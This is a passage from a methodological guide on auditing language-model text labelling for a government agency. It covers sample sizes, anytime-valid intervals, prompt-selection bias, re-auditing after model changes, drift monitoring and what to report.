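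In an experiment estimating how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. On misinformation in headlines, it needed 616 instead of 742. Overall, it needed roughly 10–25% fewer human labels.

These savings are relative to other methods that let the auditor check results as labels come in. The agreement rate on Chatbot Arena was about 62%, so an ordinary interval ten points wide would take about 360 random human labels if the auditor fixed that number in advance. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, with about 2,000 human labels, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, and an ordinary one calculated once at the end was 3.4 points wide. An agency that can fix its sample size in advance and keep to it should use an ordinary interval.

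Checking results as the data arrive is more useful when nobody can predict how large an effect will be. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) studied surveys in which people choose between invented profiles. When the true effect was 25% larger than planned for, stopping early saved more than 20% of the sample on average. In the full data from an old survey of 18,021 people, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and anytime-valid intervals did so for 20. Choosing the method's tuning parameter after seeing the data invalidates its guarantee.

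Gao and colleagues found that choosing items by disagreement among the models was much worse than choosing them at random, because models can disagree about items that people find easy. Their experiments also let people label up to 20% of the items, while the agency can afford to have only 0.1% of its comments labeled. When each comment has such a low chance of being labeled, a single human label could swing the estimate sharply, so the program would have to bet very cautiously. The agency could instead draw 10,000 random comments and run the method on those.

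### When an old audit no longer applies

If the agency rewrites its prompt to fix the errors in its audit sample and then measures the new prompt on the same comments, the prompt will look better than it is, because the agency wrote the new instructions to suit those comments. Fang and colleagues point out that merely choosing between prompts has a similar effect, known as the winner's curse. Suppose the agency tries ten prompts on the same 200 random comments, and every prompt has a true error rate of 4.4%. Even if the prompts share many of their errors, with a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of the ten measured error rates will be about 3% on average.

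One recommendation is to divide the labelled texts into three parts, with 10–20% for writing and revising prompts, 40–60% for comparing a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% for measuring the best candidate's performance once. Lin and Zhang recommend at least 100 to 200 random texts for developing the prompt and as many again for the final evaluation. Those numbers are too small for a rare category. If 8% of comments are complaints, 200 random comments would contain about 16 of them, and the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 17 percentage points.

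An unacceptable prompt can still pass by chance when the agency draws a fresh sample after every revision. If the agency revises such a prompt five times without improving it, and each audit has a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable prompt, the chance that at least one version passes is 23%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agency can allow a 1% risk in each audit. It should also report all five audits.

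Other changes also limit what an old audit can establish:

| What changes | What the old audit is still good for | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, after someone read the sample's errors | Developing further prompts | Draw a new sample |
| The model or its version | Testing the new model, if nobody tuned anything on the sample | Run the new model on the audited comments |
| A category's definition | Finding hard cases | Have coders label a new sample under the new definition |
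| The source of the comments | A rough guess for planning | Draw a sample from the new source |

Model changes are the easiest to miss, because companies sometimes update the model behind a service without announcing it. Camuffo and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact version and keep a fixed set of texts with known labels. They should rerun the model on this set whenever the provider, version or numerical precision changes, and perhaps every quarter in a long project. If performance drops materially, they should pause the labelling or go back to the earlier version.

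The agency needs a small random sample of new comments every month, because a fixed set can't reveal a change in the comments themselves, such as a new topic that confuses the model. One coder would need five hours to read 100 comments that the model labelled as complaints. A fall in precision from 68% to 50% would usually show up in the first month, but confirming a fall to 60% could take half a year. A similar sample of the other comments would contain only one or two misses a month, so detecting a change in sensitivity would take much longer.

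Repeating the check every month also raises the chance that at least one check gives a wrong result, so the agency needs a stricter threshold for each one. It shouldn't simply pool all the months in an anytime-valid interval that assumes a stable population, because good results from the early months would hide a recent decline.

### What to report

Reports often leave out what readers need to judge the labels. Desai and colleagues found such gaps in leading social-science journals. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) found them in software-engineering research, where, for many tasks done with language models, authors did not discuss how the models might threaten the results. Within the group of threats that authors mentioned most often, classification and labelling errors were the most common.

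| What to state | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The intended use, the tolerance and when the agency set it | Choosing a tolerance to fit the result |
| Every model, prompt and setting tried, and every audit | Reporting only the combination that gave a convenient answer |
| Model version, dates, batch size and treatment of unusable answers | Making the run impossible to repeat, or hiding texts the model refused to label |
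| Strata, numbers drawn and selection probabilities | Presenting a check of the positive labels as an audit of the whole run |
| Which labelled texts the agency used to develop the prompt | Measuring a prompt on the texts that shaped it |
| Who the coders were, what they saw, how well they agreed and how they treated unclear texts | Using reference labels that copy the model or come from careless readers |
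| Misses and false alarms for each category and group | Hiding a failure on a rare category, or a false gap between groups, behind high accuracy |
| Confidence intervals and the rule for stopping | Mistaking a lucky sample for accurate labels |
| Both the uncorrected and the corrected results | Hiding how much the conclusion depends on the correction |

The list of configurations is the hardest item for readers to reconstruct. It matters because Baumann and colleagues found that someone who tries enough configurations can nearly always get a false finding. Fang and colleagues suggest having the script log every prompt, setting and answer automatically. These logs can contain personal information, so the agency would have to check and perhaps redact them before publishing.

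For the comment run, a short statement could report most of this: "The model labelled 100,000 of 1,000,000 comments as complaints. We randomly sampled 311 of these and 689 of the others, with both sample sizes fixed in advance. Two coders labelled each sampled comment without seeing the model's label, and a third settled their disagreements. The corrected total is 79,600 complaints, with a 95% interval of 70,300 to 88,900. Of the labelled complaints, 68% were genuine (63–73%), and the model found 85% of all complaints (75–93%). We tried three prompts, all on other comments, before drawing this sample."
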